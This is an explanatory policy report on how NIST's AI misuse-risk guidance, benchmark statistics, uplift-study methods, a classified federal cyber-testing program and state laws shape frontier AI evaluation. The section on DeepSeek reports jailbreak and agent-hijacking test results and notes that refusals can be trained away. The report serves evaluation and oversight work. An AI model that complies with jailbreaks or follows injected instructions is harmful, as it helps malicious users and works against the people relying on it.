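US AISI and UK AISI departed most from the guidance after taking their measurements. Under the guidance, a developer uses test results to estimate how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do. The two institutes made no such estimate and warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or unsafe to release. This was proper because neither had authority over the release, but it left out the step for which developers most needed an example.

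### From o1 to DeepSeek and chemistry

The December 2024 test of o1 covered biology, cybersecurity and software development but not safeguards. Of the same 40 public cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 18 (45 percent) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35 percent). o1 solved every task that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them did. It therefore differed from the best comparison model on only four tasks, all of which o1 solved. If the two models were equally good and chance decided which one solved each of those four, one or the other would win all four about one time in eight. The result suggests that o1 was better but doesn't settle the matter.

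In September 2025, after its first renaming, the institute published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When evaluators used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that model were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

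The jailbreak tests followed the guidance's advice to red-team safeguards, and the American models provided a baseline. In other ways the evaluation had moved away from the guidance. The institute tested models that were already public, compared their costs, and measured how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives. The guidance's procedure for managing misuse risk does not include cost or political narratives.

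The 94 percent figure also needs some care as evidence about misuse. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and train the model not to refuse, so its refusals would be a weak barrier to a determined criminal even if no jailbreak worked. The figure is more informative about casual misuse and about the protection a company would have to add to a product built on the model.

The institute has also turned to outside companies for new tests. In October 2026, the AI company Scale published a benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with the institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem is meant to help government agencies determine the risks of models in chemistry. The 2024 tests had no chemistry section, although the misuse guidance covers chemical and biological weapons in the same appendix. Such a benchmark can fill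 part of the gap between general advice and an actual test, but an agency would still have to work out who might misuse a high-scoring model and what else that person would need.

### What does a benchmark score mean?

On January 30, 2026, the institute released an initial public draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which has the number NIST AI 800-2. It took comments until March 31. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a computer gives to a model and scores, like the cybersecurity challenges in the 2024 tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the announcement of the draft, divides its practices into three groups:

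- defining the purpose of an evaluation and choosing benchmarks;
- setting up and running the evaluation;
- analyzing and reporting the results.

The misuse guidance covers the same stages, but much of it is about what to do before and after a test. AI 800-2 is for the technical staff who run tests, whether they work for a developer, an outside evaluator or a company that uses the model. NIST also hopes it will help people who read evaluation reports, such as purchasing staff. The hospital in the earlier example might use it to ask a supplier how the supplier arrived at a high accuracy score.

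NIST says the draft draws partly on the institute's experience of testing advanced models with American AI companies. This makes it a clearer case of evaluators shaping guidance than the changes between the two drafts of the misuse guidance. Commenters' influence will be harder to trace because the institute said it didn't plan to publish their feedback.

NIST accepts that benchmarks can't meet every goal of an evaluation, but recommends them especially to organizations short of time, expertise or money. This fits its misuse guidance, in which cheap automated tests come first and worrying results lead to more realistic tests.

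A related publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics of benchmark scores. Executive Gov reports that NIST distinguishes between *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy*, its expected performance on a wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and each needs its own calculation.

The 2024 cybersecurity result makes the difference easy to see. Suppose the model would solve the same 13 of the 40 challenges every time and always fail the other 27. Its benchmark accuracy is then exactly 32.5 percent, with no uncertainty at all. Now treat the 40 challenges as a sample from all the similar challenges that someone might have written. The standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary from sample to sample, is:

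√(0.325 × 0.675 / 40) ≈ 0.074

This is about 7 percentage points, so a 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 18 to 47 percent. The best comparison model, at 35 percent, solved one more task. For a developer judging the model's general hacking ability, the two scores are practically the same.

US AISI and UK AISI had already calculated their standard errors across tasks, and had explained that these mainly reflected the choice of tasks. What AI 800-3 adds is a more powerful tool, a family of statistical models called *generalized linear mixed models*. In a simple version, a model has an ability *a*, each question has a difficulty *d*, and the chance *p* of a correct answer follows from the difference between them:

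ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50 percent. If its ability is higher by 1, the chance is about 73 percent. The evaluator treats the difficulties as draws from a larger population of questions to estimate both the model's ability and how much difficulty varies across the benchmark. A few very hard questions and many easy ones can produce the same average as a set of moderately difficult ones, but the two sets provide different information about a new model.

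According to Executive Gov, NIST considers that these models estimate uncertainty more precisely when evaluators specify them correctly. Most evaluators still use simpler methods, which makes some sense because a more complex calculation can make a result look more certain than it is if the assumptions about difficulty are wrong. A small company without a statistician may do better to report a plain standard error and state clearly what its tasks represent.

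None of these calculations would detect that a model had seen the answers during training. In the misuse guidance, the institute asks developers to check for this, but the check is difficult for anyone who didn't train the model. NIST took a different approach with its AI Technology Evaluation, a platform it unveiled in July 2026 that provides exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A developer can't train a model, even by accident, on questions it has never had. But outsiders can't inspect those questions for mistakes or judge whether they resemble the work that a model will do, so they have to trust the organization that keeps the test. The questions also lose some of their value each time someone sends them to a model on a company's own servers.

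### A separate document on uplift studies

Uplift studies measure what people can do with a model, whereas benchmarks measure the model itself. The misuse guidance included only a short passage of advice on uplift studies, in its chemical and biological appendix. On November 24, 2026, NIST released a separate document on them, SP 2400-801, as an initial public draft open for comment until February 22, 2027.

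A uniform method would have to cover much more than the misuse guidance did. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a proposal published six months before NIST's draft, draws on fields that have used such trials for longer, including medicine, economics and psychology. It uses a standard list of four kinds of *validity*, or ways a conclusion can be sound or unsound, and adds a fifth principle on transparency and verification. The table applies all five principles to the biology studies described earlier and to the advice in the misuse guidance.

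| Principle | Question for an uplift study | Closest advice in the misuse guidance | Problem in an earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical conclusion validity | Could chance explain the difference, or hide one? | Recruit enough participants to rule out a worrying effect | OpenAI's study of 100 people could detect only very large effects |
| Internal validity | Did the model cause the difference? | Test skills at the start; keep the groups from sharing information | In RAND's study, who was in a team probably mattered more than the model |
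| Construct validity | Does the score measure the ability that matters? | Allow repeated attempts at laboratory tasks | Written plans and answers stood in for laboratory work |
| External validity | Would the result hold for other people, models and conditions? | Look closely at the best performers | The 2025 laboratory trial tested only people with little experience |
| Transparency and verification | Can others check or repeat the study? | Describe each evaluation in enough detail for someone else to repeat it | Safety concerns can limit what researchers publish |

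The misuse guidance includes advice relevant to each heading, but it gives developers little help with conflicts between them. Realistic laboratory work improves construct validity, but it is slow and expensive. Researchers can therefore include fewer participants, which weakens the statistics. The 2025 laboratory trial had this problem, since very few of its participants completed the whole workflow.

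The choice of comparison group matters even more, because the misuse guidance covers only marginal risk. Suppose Northfield asks volunteers to carry out a mock invoice fraud, and 10 percent succeed with the internet alone, 18 percent with a competitor's model already on sale, and 20 percent with Northfield's new model. The new model adds 10 percentage points over the internet alone, but 2 over the competitor's model, which a fraud ring already has access to.

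The second comparison is the relevant one under the guidance, but it requires far more volunteers. Northfield would need about 200 in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 10 to 20 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. It would need about 6,000 in each group to detect an increase from 18 to 20 percent. Few companies would recruit 12,000 people for one test of one kind of misuse. Most would run a smaller study, find no significant difference and be tempted to report that the model adds no risk.

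A developer can avoid this mistake by reporting the largest effect that its study could not rule out. Suppose Northfield has 100 volunteers in each group and finds 18 successes with the competitor's model and 20 with its own. The estimated difference is 2 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −9 to +13, so Northfield's model could still make fraud much easier. Northfield should decide whether a 13-point increase is within its risk tolerance before it sees the data.

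An internet-only group in every study would show the combined size of the small increases from successive models. But such a group would become less natural over time, as search engines build AI answers into their results and fewer volunteers are used to working without a chatbot. Researchers in 2026 have to specify which tools "the internet" includes, whereas in 2024 they could still treat it as an obvious point of comparison.

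### Executive Order 14409 and the classified tests

While NIST was publishing drafts on measurement, the White House set up a testing program that outsiders can't examine. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy analysis by Mingyan Liu, explains how it works:

1. A small group of national security officials develops a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities.
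2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models meet a classified threshold. These become "covered frontier models".
3. The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", which include companies that run critical infrastructure.

The White House completed the resulting framework in August, by the order's deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests cover only cyber capabilities and that the government invites companies to take part but does not require them to. CBS News found that the White House had not released the framework. In October, the Federation of American Scientists still described the assessments as classified.

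The order is narrower than President Biden's, which went beyond hacking and made reporting compulsory. Biden's order used a public threshold for training compute, which was crude because compute is only loosely related to what a model can do. A threshold based on measured hacking ability is closer to the danger. But Northfield could have worked out for itself whether Biden's order applied to it, and it can't do that with a threshold it isn't allowed to see.

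There are good arguments for keeping parts of such a test secret. Developers can't train a model to pass a test they haven't seen, and a detailed list of the tasks a model does well could help a foreign intelligence service. The NSA also knows attack methods that a public benchmark could never include.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. An outside evaluator can't run the test on another model, and a researcher can't point out that a task has a faulty answer or that the agents had poor tools. Both problems occurred in the 2024 tests, where staff found and fixed bugs even after careful preparation. A developer that receives a bad result may not learn enough to improve its safeguards. No one outside the government can compare the classified procedure with AI 800-2 to see whether federal evaluators follow NIST's advice.

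The Federation of American Scientists is most concerned that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centers have secure facilities and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since the order has none.

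Such assessors would be independent of AI companies but less independent of the government, because they already work for some of the agencies in charge of the benchmark. They could catch technical errors, but they would have reasons not to embarrass a sponsor. They also wouldn't make the methods available to anyone else.

The 2024 tests show how evaluators can disclose their methods without revealing the questions. Thirty-two of the UK institute's 47 cybersecurity challenges were private, but the joint report still explained how the agents worked, how many attempts counted and how the testers calculated uncertainty. The White House could publish the same kind of information about its own tests while keeping the tasks and the threshold classified. Northfield still wouldn't know whether its model was covered, but it could run a comparable test on public challenges and see where its methods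 differed from the government's.

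## Have developers and independent evaluators used the guidance?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refer in public documents to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Their connection to the Generative AI Profile and the misuse-risk guidance, both released in July 2024, is weaker. Some of their practices closely resemble the misuse-risk guidance, but many of those practices predate it, and NIST took several from the companies.

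### Where developers mention NIST

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets the European Union's code of practice and California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. OpenAI writes that "emerging national and international AI risk management standards" inform its approach, and it names the AI RMF and ISO 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. It also credits METR's proposal for scaling policies. The framework mentions the AI RMF only once and does not name the Generative AI Profile or the misuse guidance.

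Anthropic writes on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, that it works with NIST to strengthen the AI RMF and contributes research findings to the accompanying playbook. This describes Anthropic's contributions to NIST's work, not its use of NIST's guidance. When Anthropic announced its SB 53 framework in December 2025, it wrote that much of the content had evolved from practices it had followed for years, and it didn't mention NIST.

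Google's *AI responsibility update* (2025) reports that outside assessors used the governance part of the AI RMF and ISO 42001 to rate Google Cloud AI "mature". Google also links to the AI RMF in a report to the OECD. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a footnote on the wider discussion that informed it, with six links to material from the British government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group), but none to NIST.

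| Document | Date | Reference found | Level of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | May 2026 | AI RMF, once; neither July 2024 document | Mention of the AI RMF only |
| Anthropic, Transparency Hub | Updated July 2026 | Work with NIST on the AI RMF | Mention |
| Anthropic, announcement of its SB 53 framework | December 2025 | None | None |
| Google, *AI responsibility update* | February 2025 | Outside rating that used the AI RMF | Claimed alignment |
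| Google, report to the OECD | 2025 | Link to the AI RMF | Mention |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | April 2026 | Footnote with six links, none to NIST | None in the footnote |

Google Cloud's rating is the strongest entry because someone outside the team compared its practices with the AI RMF. But the AI RMF is so flexible that the rating doesn't show which tests Google runs on a model. It also doesn't show whether Google used the Profile, since a company can follow the AI RMF without reading the Profile.

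ISO 42001 appears beside the AI RMF in several of these documents, probably because it is more useful to a company that wants to offer customers proof. An auditor can certify that an organization meets ISO 42001, but NIST issues no certificate for the AI RMF. Anthropic has an ISO 42001 certificate, and Google has certification for its Gemini app, Google Cloud and Workspace.

Working with NIST's institute is also different from following its advice, since a developer can submit a model for testing and still ignore all 94 recommendations in the misuse guidance. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* mentions developers' partnership with the institute as one of the "building blocks" of a national safety framework. Anthropic lists the institute among the organizations that have tested its models.

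### Security standards are separate evidence

NIST has published cybersecurity standards for decades and refers developers to several of them in its misuse guidance, including SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls. A developer that cites SP 800-53 may have kept using a standard its security staff already knew, so the citation would be very weak evidence that anyone had read the misuse guidance. OpenAI doesn't cite even these older standards in its 2026 framework. It describes its security program as aligned with four ISO standards and supported by SOC 2 audits, a common type of outside review.

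RAND's five security levels for model weights, which NIST left out of the guidance, provide a better test. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic expects that, for two of its four capability thresholds, an adequate industry-wide response would mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article in the newsletter *Frontier Risk*, reports that Google DeepMind now has a "Security Level 2+" standard for misuse risks. The standard adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups to RAND's second level.

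RAND's research therefore reached both developers without NIST's help, and with more of its detail intact.

### What NIST took from developers

The endnotes to the second draft show that companies influenced NIST. In them, the U.S. AI Safety Institute cites documents developers wrote about their own models, tests and policies.

| Developer's document | Use in the second draft |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 system card (2023) | Example of publishing test methods and results |
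| Anthropic's addendum to its model card for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Example of publishing test methods and results |
| OpenAI's o1 system card (2024) | Evidence that leading models often match experts on easier chemistry and biology tasks |
| OpenAI's experiment on biological threats (2024) | Example of an uplift study |
| Anthropic's updated scaling policy (October 2024) | Source in the chemical and biological appendix |
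| Google's Project Naptime (2024), on testing models' hacking abilities | Source in the cyber appendix |

These citations make later similarities hard to interpret. OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card before the institute existed. The institute then recommended regular transparency reports and pointed to that card as an example. When OpenAI publishes another system card, it meets the recommendation but also continues a practice that helped inspire it.

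Someone who compared only the final texts of Anthropic's scaling policy and the institute's misuse guidance could easily get the direction of influence wrong. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, and the institute cited it in the first draft of the guidance. Less than three months after that draft, on October 15, 2024, Anthropic released a major revision of its policy. In announcing it, Anthropic credited a year of experience with its own policy and risk management in "other high-consequence industries". The institute cited the revision in its second draft three months later.

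The institute followed company practice selectively. It cites Anthropic's policy alongside an article that found OpenAI's tests for CBRN risks unclear. It also declined some advice to follow industry practice more closely. In its comment on the first draft, GovAI wanted NIST to recommend the safety frameworks that companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and to allow for *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. The institute dropped its own advice to set a risk threshold for each threat profile, as GovAI would have liked, but didn't replace it with capability thresholds. The main text of the second draft mentions the Seoul promises only as something to consider when writing transparency reports.

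Developers also commented collectively through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic co-founded. The forum's *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024) asked the institute to keep the guidance consistent with the AI RMF and the Commerce Department's report on open models. Consistency appeals to a company that already has a safety policy because it reduces how much the company has to change.

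### What the dates rule out

Frontier safety frameworks began before NIST's misuse guidance, so the guidance can't be their origin. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR's work in 2023 and its first trial to that September, ten months before NIST's first draft. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page dates the first version of the company's framework to May 17, 2024, ten weeks before the draft.

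Some ideas in the frameworks are equally old. Anthropic (2023) limited its first policy to devastation that a model directly caused and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". This is a form of marginal risk, a concept the institute adopted later.

The guidance could still have influenced revisions, though the dates alone don't show that it did. Since the first draft, Anthropic has issued eight new versions of its policy and Google DeepMind has issued three. Google DeepMind released one of its revisions on February 4, 2025, 20 days after the institute's second draft and about six months after the first.

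The developers' frameworks are structured differently from the institute's guidance, which suggests that the guidance did not have a large effect on them. OpenAI sorts models into tiers, Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", and Anthropic's policy has thresholds for both capability and use. All three start with what a model can do, whereas the institute's procedure starts with a particular attacker and estimates how much additional harm the model would let that attacker cause.

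If Northfield used a capability threshold to deal with invoice fraud, it might require stronger safeguards once its model could write a believable message from a supplier in nine out of ten attempts. Under the misuse guidance, Northfield would have to estimate how often the fraud ring would succeed and how much money it would steal. A threshold is much easier to test, but the estimate is closer to what people care about. A developer that had rebuilt its framework around NIST's guidance would probably have added more estimates like this.

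### A close look at OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's 2026 framework is a useful test case because several passages resemble the misuse guidance.

| Subject | Misuse guidance, second draft | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Write a profile of each threat before training | Develop threat models and risk scenarios |
| Simple tests | Use them to suggest that a danger is absent, and follow worrying results with costlier tests | Use them to help rule out a new threshold, and seek further evidence before concluding that a model has reached it |
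| Elicitation | Allow for attackers who put in more effort than the evaluators | Treat the result of one round of elicitation as a lower bound |
| Safety margin | Consider a buffer between estimated and real-world risk | Include safety margins when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk |
| Release | Modify or delay it if the risk isn't adequately managed | Don't deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough |
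| Records | Record why the risk is within tolerance | Record why the risk is acceptable and what could invalidate that judgment |

The similarities in the table don't prove that OpenAI worked from NIST's draft, because any competent evaluator could reach the same conclusions independently. The passage on simple tests is particularly close, since in both documents these tests serve mainly to rule out danger.

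OpenAI's wording more likely comes from Davidson and colleagues, who had already advised treating test results as a lower bound. OpenAI's safety margin is also closer to their buffer than to the institute's. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence, so its margin applies to test results.

Much more of OpenAI's document comes from the EU's code of practice. It covers risk identification, risk analysis and then "risk acceptance determination", the same three headings that METR (2025) uses in an example framework based mainly on the code. It also covers the code's four categories of risk, including loss of control and harmful manipulation, and cites a numbered appendix of the code to explain when OpenAI may leave a safety report unchanged because a model is "similarly safe or safer".

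OpenAI's announcement fits this explanation, since it described the framework as an account of how the company's practices align with "emerging legal requirements" in California and the EU. The distinctive wording, the exact citation and this stated reason together meet the standard for traceable adoption of the EU code, but the framework has only general similarities to NIST's two documents.

OpenAI's framework also differs from the misuse guidance. It says OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for help, which leaves their involvement optional. It also doesn't promise to protect outside researchers from lawsuits, though that protection is one of the institute's firmer recommendations. OpenAI could make that promise in another policy, so the omission shows only that it didn't organize this document around the guidance.

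Anthropic's SB 53 framework changed in a way that also fits the EU code. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the framework covered cyberattacks, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic also listed harmful manipulation, so the framework covered all four of the code's categories. The misuse guidance would not have prompted a separate category for either loss of control or manipulation.

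### Fixed and moving baselines

Developers differ from the guidance, and from one another, on what to compare a model with. OpenAI's second tier for CBRN risks covers models that give novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Both baselines stay fixed as technology improves.

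When Google DeepMind decides whether to accept a misuse risk, it uses a moving baseline based on what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. If similar models have few safeguards, it expects its own model to add little risk. NIST's misuse-risk guidance recommends the same kind of baseline.

The choice could change Northfield's decision. Suppose the fraud ring would succeed 2 percent of the time with tools from 2021, 3 percent with a competitor's current model and 3.2 percent with Northfield's. Each success would cost the victim $50 million.

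| Baseline | Added chance of success | Added expected loss per year | Within Northfield's limit of $0.25 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 1.2 percentage points | $0.6 million | No |
| Competitor's current model | 0.2 percentage points | $0.1 million | Yes |

A fixed baseline, like an internet-only group in an uplift study, shows the combined effect of successive models but gets harder to test over time. Another weakness is that holding back Northfield's model would do little good if the fraud ring could use the competitor's model the same day. OpenAI uses its baseline to assign models to tiers, not to calculate a financial loss, but it faces the same problem in deciding what counts as help.

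Google DeepMind's approach closely matches the guidance, but this doesn't show that NIST influenced it. Kapoor and colleagues had published their framework for marginal risk before the first draft, and the Commerce Department's report on open models had recommended the same idea. Google DeepMind could have taken it from either source or worked it out for itself.

### Has a decision changed?

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections against misuse and theft, which its previous model hadn't needed. Anthropic prepared them because it expected that upcoming models might reach a threshold in its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and it gave that policy as the basis for the safeguards. The decision would have qualified for the highest level of uptake if NIST's guidance had been the reason for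 it.

The case shows that a voluntary document can affect a release. It helped that Anthropic had written the policy itself and specified in advance which safeguards each ability would require. The misuse guidance lets the developer decide which abilities call for safeguards and what those safeguards should be.

A company can also loosen its own policy. Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, it separated the steps it plans to take by itself from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

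That argument is about competition and does not involve NIST. Critics would also have found little in the misuse guidance to use against the change, because a company can revise its risk tolerance and still follow the guidance.

Public documents can't show whether the guidance had any effect inside these companies. An engineer might have improved a red-teaming exercise after reading the draft, and the company's lawyers might have preferred not to cite an unfinished document. In the public documents, these developers explain their main choices by pointing to their own policies, METR and the law.

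### Independent evaluators as suppliers

Independent evaluators have more visibly contributed to the guidance than used it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute cites METR's guidelines on elicitation and two software packages for running evaluations, Inspect from the UK institute and Vivaria from METR. All three existed before the second draft.

| Organization | Connection with the guidance | What it shows |
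|---|---|---|
| METR | The institute cites its elicitation guidelines and software | Influence on NIST |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ran joint tests with the US institute in 2024; the draft cites its software | Influence on NIST and shared development |
| Apollo Research | Sent NIST comments on loss of control and AI agents | Attempted influence on NIST |
| Frontier Model Forum | Commented on the first draft | Mention, and attempted influence on NIST |

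METR could have based its example framework for developers on NIST's guidance when it last updated the framework in August 2025, but it relied mainly on the EU code, then on its own summary of company policies. The code had legal consequences for developers and the misuse guidance was still a draft, so a template based on the code would be more useful to most developers.

Evaluators also have less of the guidance to adopt, because many of the recommendations concern decisions that only a developer can make, such as when to release a model or who may access its weights. The institute suggests that evaluators consult the sections on identifying, measuring and mitigating risk and on monitoring misuse. An evaluator could follow all the relevant advice on testing without having a reason to mention the document.

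### Could the guidance help slower companies?

Guidance can be useful without being original. The leading developers employ people who follow this research closely, but a smaller company may have one person responsible for safety. That person could save months by starting with a free document that collects what others have learned.

Most AI companies could improve their safety frameworks greatly by adopting practices that other companies already use. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks with 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A company that adopted the best practices of all the others would score three times the median, but still only 54 percent.

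One of the six sources in Google DeepMind's footnote is the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. It collects company practices and sets out nine processes for developers' safety policies, beginning with "responsible capability scaling". The footnote only mentions the document, but it shows that developers will cite such a government document when they find it relevant.

Writing down existing practice can also make it harder to abandon. Anthropic argued, for example, that SB 53 would prevent developers from quietly dropping commitments as models improved or competition grew. The argument is weaker for the misuse guidance, because breaking a law has consequences, while a company can stop following the guidance without telling anyone.

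Free guidance and a public promise weren't enough to get some slower companies to publish a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six organizations that made the Seoul commitments but had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) found no public framework for three of the companies it assessed, more than a year after the misuse guidance became available. These companies may test their models privately. Several are based outside the United States and may pay more attention to other governments.

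Legal deadlines appear to have had more effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority over decisions. The misuse guidance would not have supplied numerical thresholds, and its second draft weakened the advice on outside experts.

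xAI's earlier framework shows how different a company's priorities can be from NIST's. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had set thresholds for expected deaths and economic damage from catastrophic misuse but hadn't described a formal process for identifying risks. The institute's guidance has the opposite strengths, with a detailed process and no number. xAI could have used it to fill a real gap.

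Smaller developers now have simpler tools than the misuse guidance, which leaves them to turn 94 recommendations into a policy themselves. METR's *Published company policies* page offers an example safety framework for "pre-frontier" AI and another based on the EU code. The EU-based example contains sample language and blank sections, and anyone may copy it freely. METR describes its examples as illustrations, not recommendations, and small companies may not be using them.

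It is even harder to find out whether companies that deploy other developers' models use the guidance. A hospital or bank rarely has a reason to publish its internal AI procedures, so it could follow the Generative AI Profile closely without the public knowing. Google Cloud's rating covers a supplier, but it doesn't show what its customers do with a model.

The Profile's distinctive action codes would make its adoption easy to recognize if such procedures became public. For example, if a hospital required staff to check the sources in AI-generated summaries and cited MS-2.5-003, the link to the Profile would be clear.

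## How have state laws given the guidance legal effect?

In Texas, a company that follows the Generative AI Profile may be able to use that as part of a defense in court. Other states' laws refer to the AI RMF or, more loosely, to "national standards". None of the six laws in the table below mentions the misuse guidance.

States have given voluntary guidance legal effect by offering a defense to companies that follow a named document, requiring companies to consider such a document when they write their own policies, or requiring them to disclose how they use standards in general.

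| State | Legal route | What the law refers to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Defense | Most recent version of the Generative AI Profile, or another recognized framework | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Colorado (2024 act) | Required program, which also helped to show reasonable care | AI RMF or ISO 42001 | Repealed before it took effect |
| Montana | Duty to consider | Latest version of the AI RMF, an ISO standard or another recognized framework | In force |
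| California | Disclosure | National and international standards, industry best practices | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Disclosure "in detail" | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | Disclosure and a yearly audit | Same as California | Disclosure and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |

### The defense in Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* prohibits a short list of practices, including developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully on grounds such as race, national origin or disability. Only the attorney general can sue over violations.

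Under section 552.105(e), a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or another person who believes there has been a violation;
- testing, including red-teaming;
- following guidelines set by state agencies;
- an internal review process, if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile or with another recognized risk management framework for AI.

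The act names the Profile, but following it is not a defense by itself. The company must also have found the violation through internal review. A company that finds the violation by red-teaming doesn't need to have followed the Profile.

Legislators didn't define "substantially complies". Lawyers usually take such a phrase to mean meeting the essential requirements despite minor departures, but NIST never said which of the Profile's actions are essential.

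The act also doesn't specify who has to prove this defense. Defendants in civil cases normally have to prove their own defenses, so the company would probably have to show that it complied and how it found the violation. A separate provision presumes that a person used reasonable care unless the attorney general shows otherwise. That presumption applies whether or not the company has used the Profile, but it may not help much because many of the prohibitions depend on what the company intended rather than how careful it was.

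### A worked example

Suppose Northfield sells landlords a program that uses its language model to read and rank rental applications. In March 2026, a product manager secretly instructs the program to rank foreign-born applicants lower. An internal reviewer finds the instruction in May and removes it. In October, a rejected applicant complains to the attorney general.

The attorney general can demand a description of the program's purpose, data and safeguards, the measures Northfield uses to evaluate it, and any other documents the investigation reasonably needs. If the attorney general concludes that Northfield broke the law, he or she must notify the company and wait 60 days before suing. If Northfield cures the violation in that time and sends a written statement with supporting documents, the attorney general cannot sue.

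The defense therefore matters most when a violation can't be cured, which may be true here because other tenants have moved into the apartments. The penalty for each incurable violation is $80,000 to $200,000, but the act doesn't specify how to count violations. If 30 people lost an apartment because of the instruction, the penalty would be at most $200,000 if a court counted one violation, but $2.4 million to $6 million if it counted one for each person.

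Northfield might first argue that one manager's intent was not the company's. If that failed, it would need these records for the defense:

1. a dated report showing that the internal review exposed the instruction;
2. a written review procedure from before May, to show that this was an established process and not a lucky accident;
3. a copy of the version of the Profile that Northfield was using;
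4. a list of the Profile's actions, with a reason for each one it left out;
5. test results, meeting minutes and program settings showing that staff did what the list claims.

The first three are easy for a well-run company to keep. The Profile's 212 optional actions complicate the fourth and fifth. If Northfield carried out 90 of them, it completed 42 percent of the total, or 75 percent if only 120 were relevant to its business. But if the 30 relevant actions it skipped include MS-2.11-002, on field tests and measures of fairness, Northfield left out some of the work most likely to have exposed the problem sooner. It could also argue that it complied fully, since NIST only suggests actions and expects organizations to choose among them.

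A judge would probably need expert witnesses to decide between these positions, and the experts could disagree in good faith. Northfield might do better to rely on ISO 42001, since the act accepts other recognized frameworks and an outside auditor's certificate is simpler to present than a list of 212 choices.

Read literally, the defense in section 552.105(e) does not require a company to fix the violation it found, and the first of the four ways of finding one could cover a company that learned of its violation only when the victim complained. A court might well reject either reading.

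### Montana and Colorado

Montana imposes a duty that is easier to meet. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) applies when a critical AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. The company or agency that deploys the system must develop a reasonable risk management policy that "considers guidance and standards in the latest version" of the AI RMF, an ISO standard or another recognized framework. The section cites the ISO standard as 4200, apparently a mistake for 42001.

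A power company could read the AI RMF, reject most of it and still comply, as long as its policy was reasonable. It could also consider the ISO standard instead of NIST's framework. It may write the policy after putting the system into operation, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

Montana's original bill was firmer. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, it required operators to be able to disable the AI system's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. An inspector could have tested this by asking the operator to do it. Legislators removed that requirement and kept only the policy.

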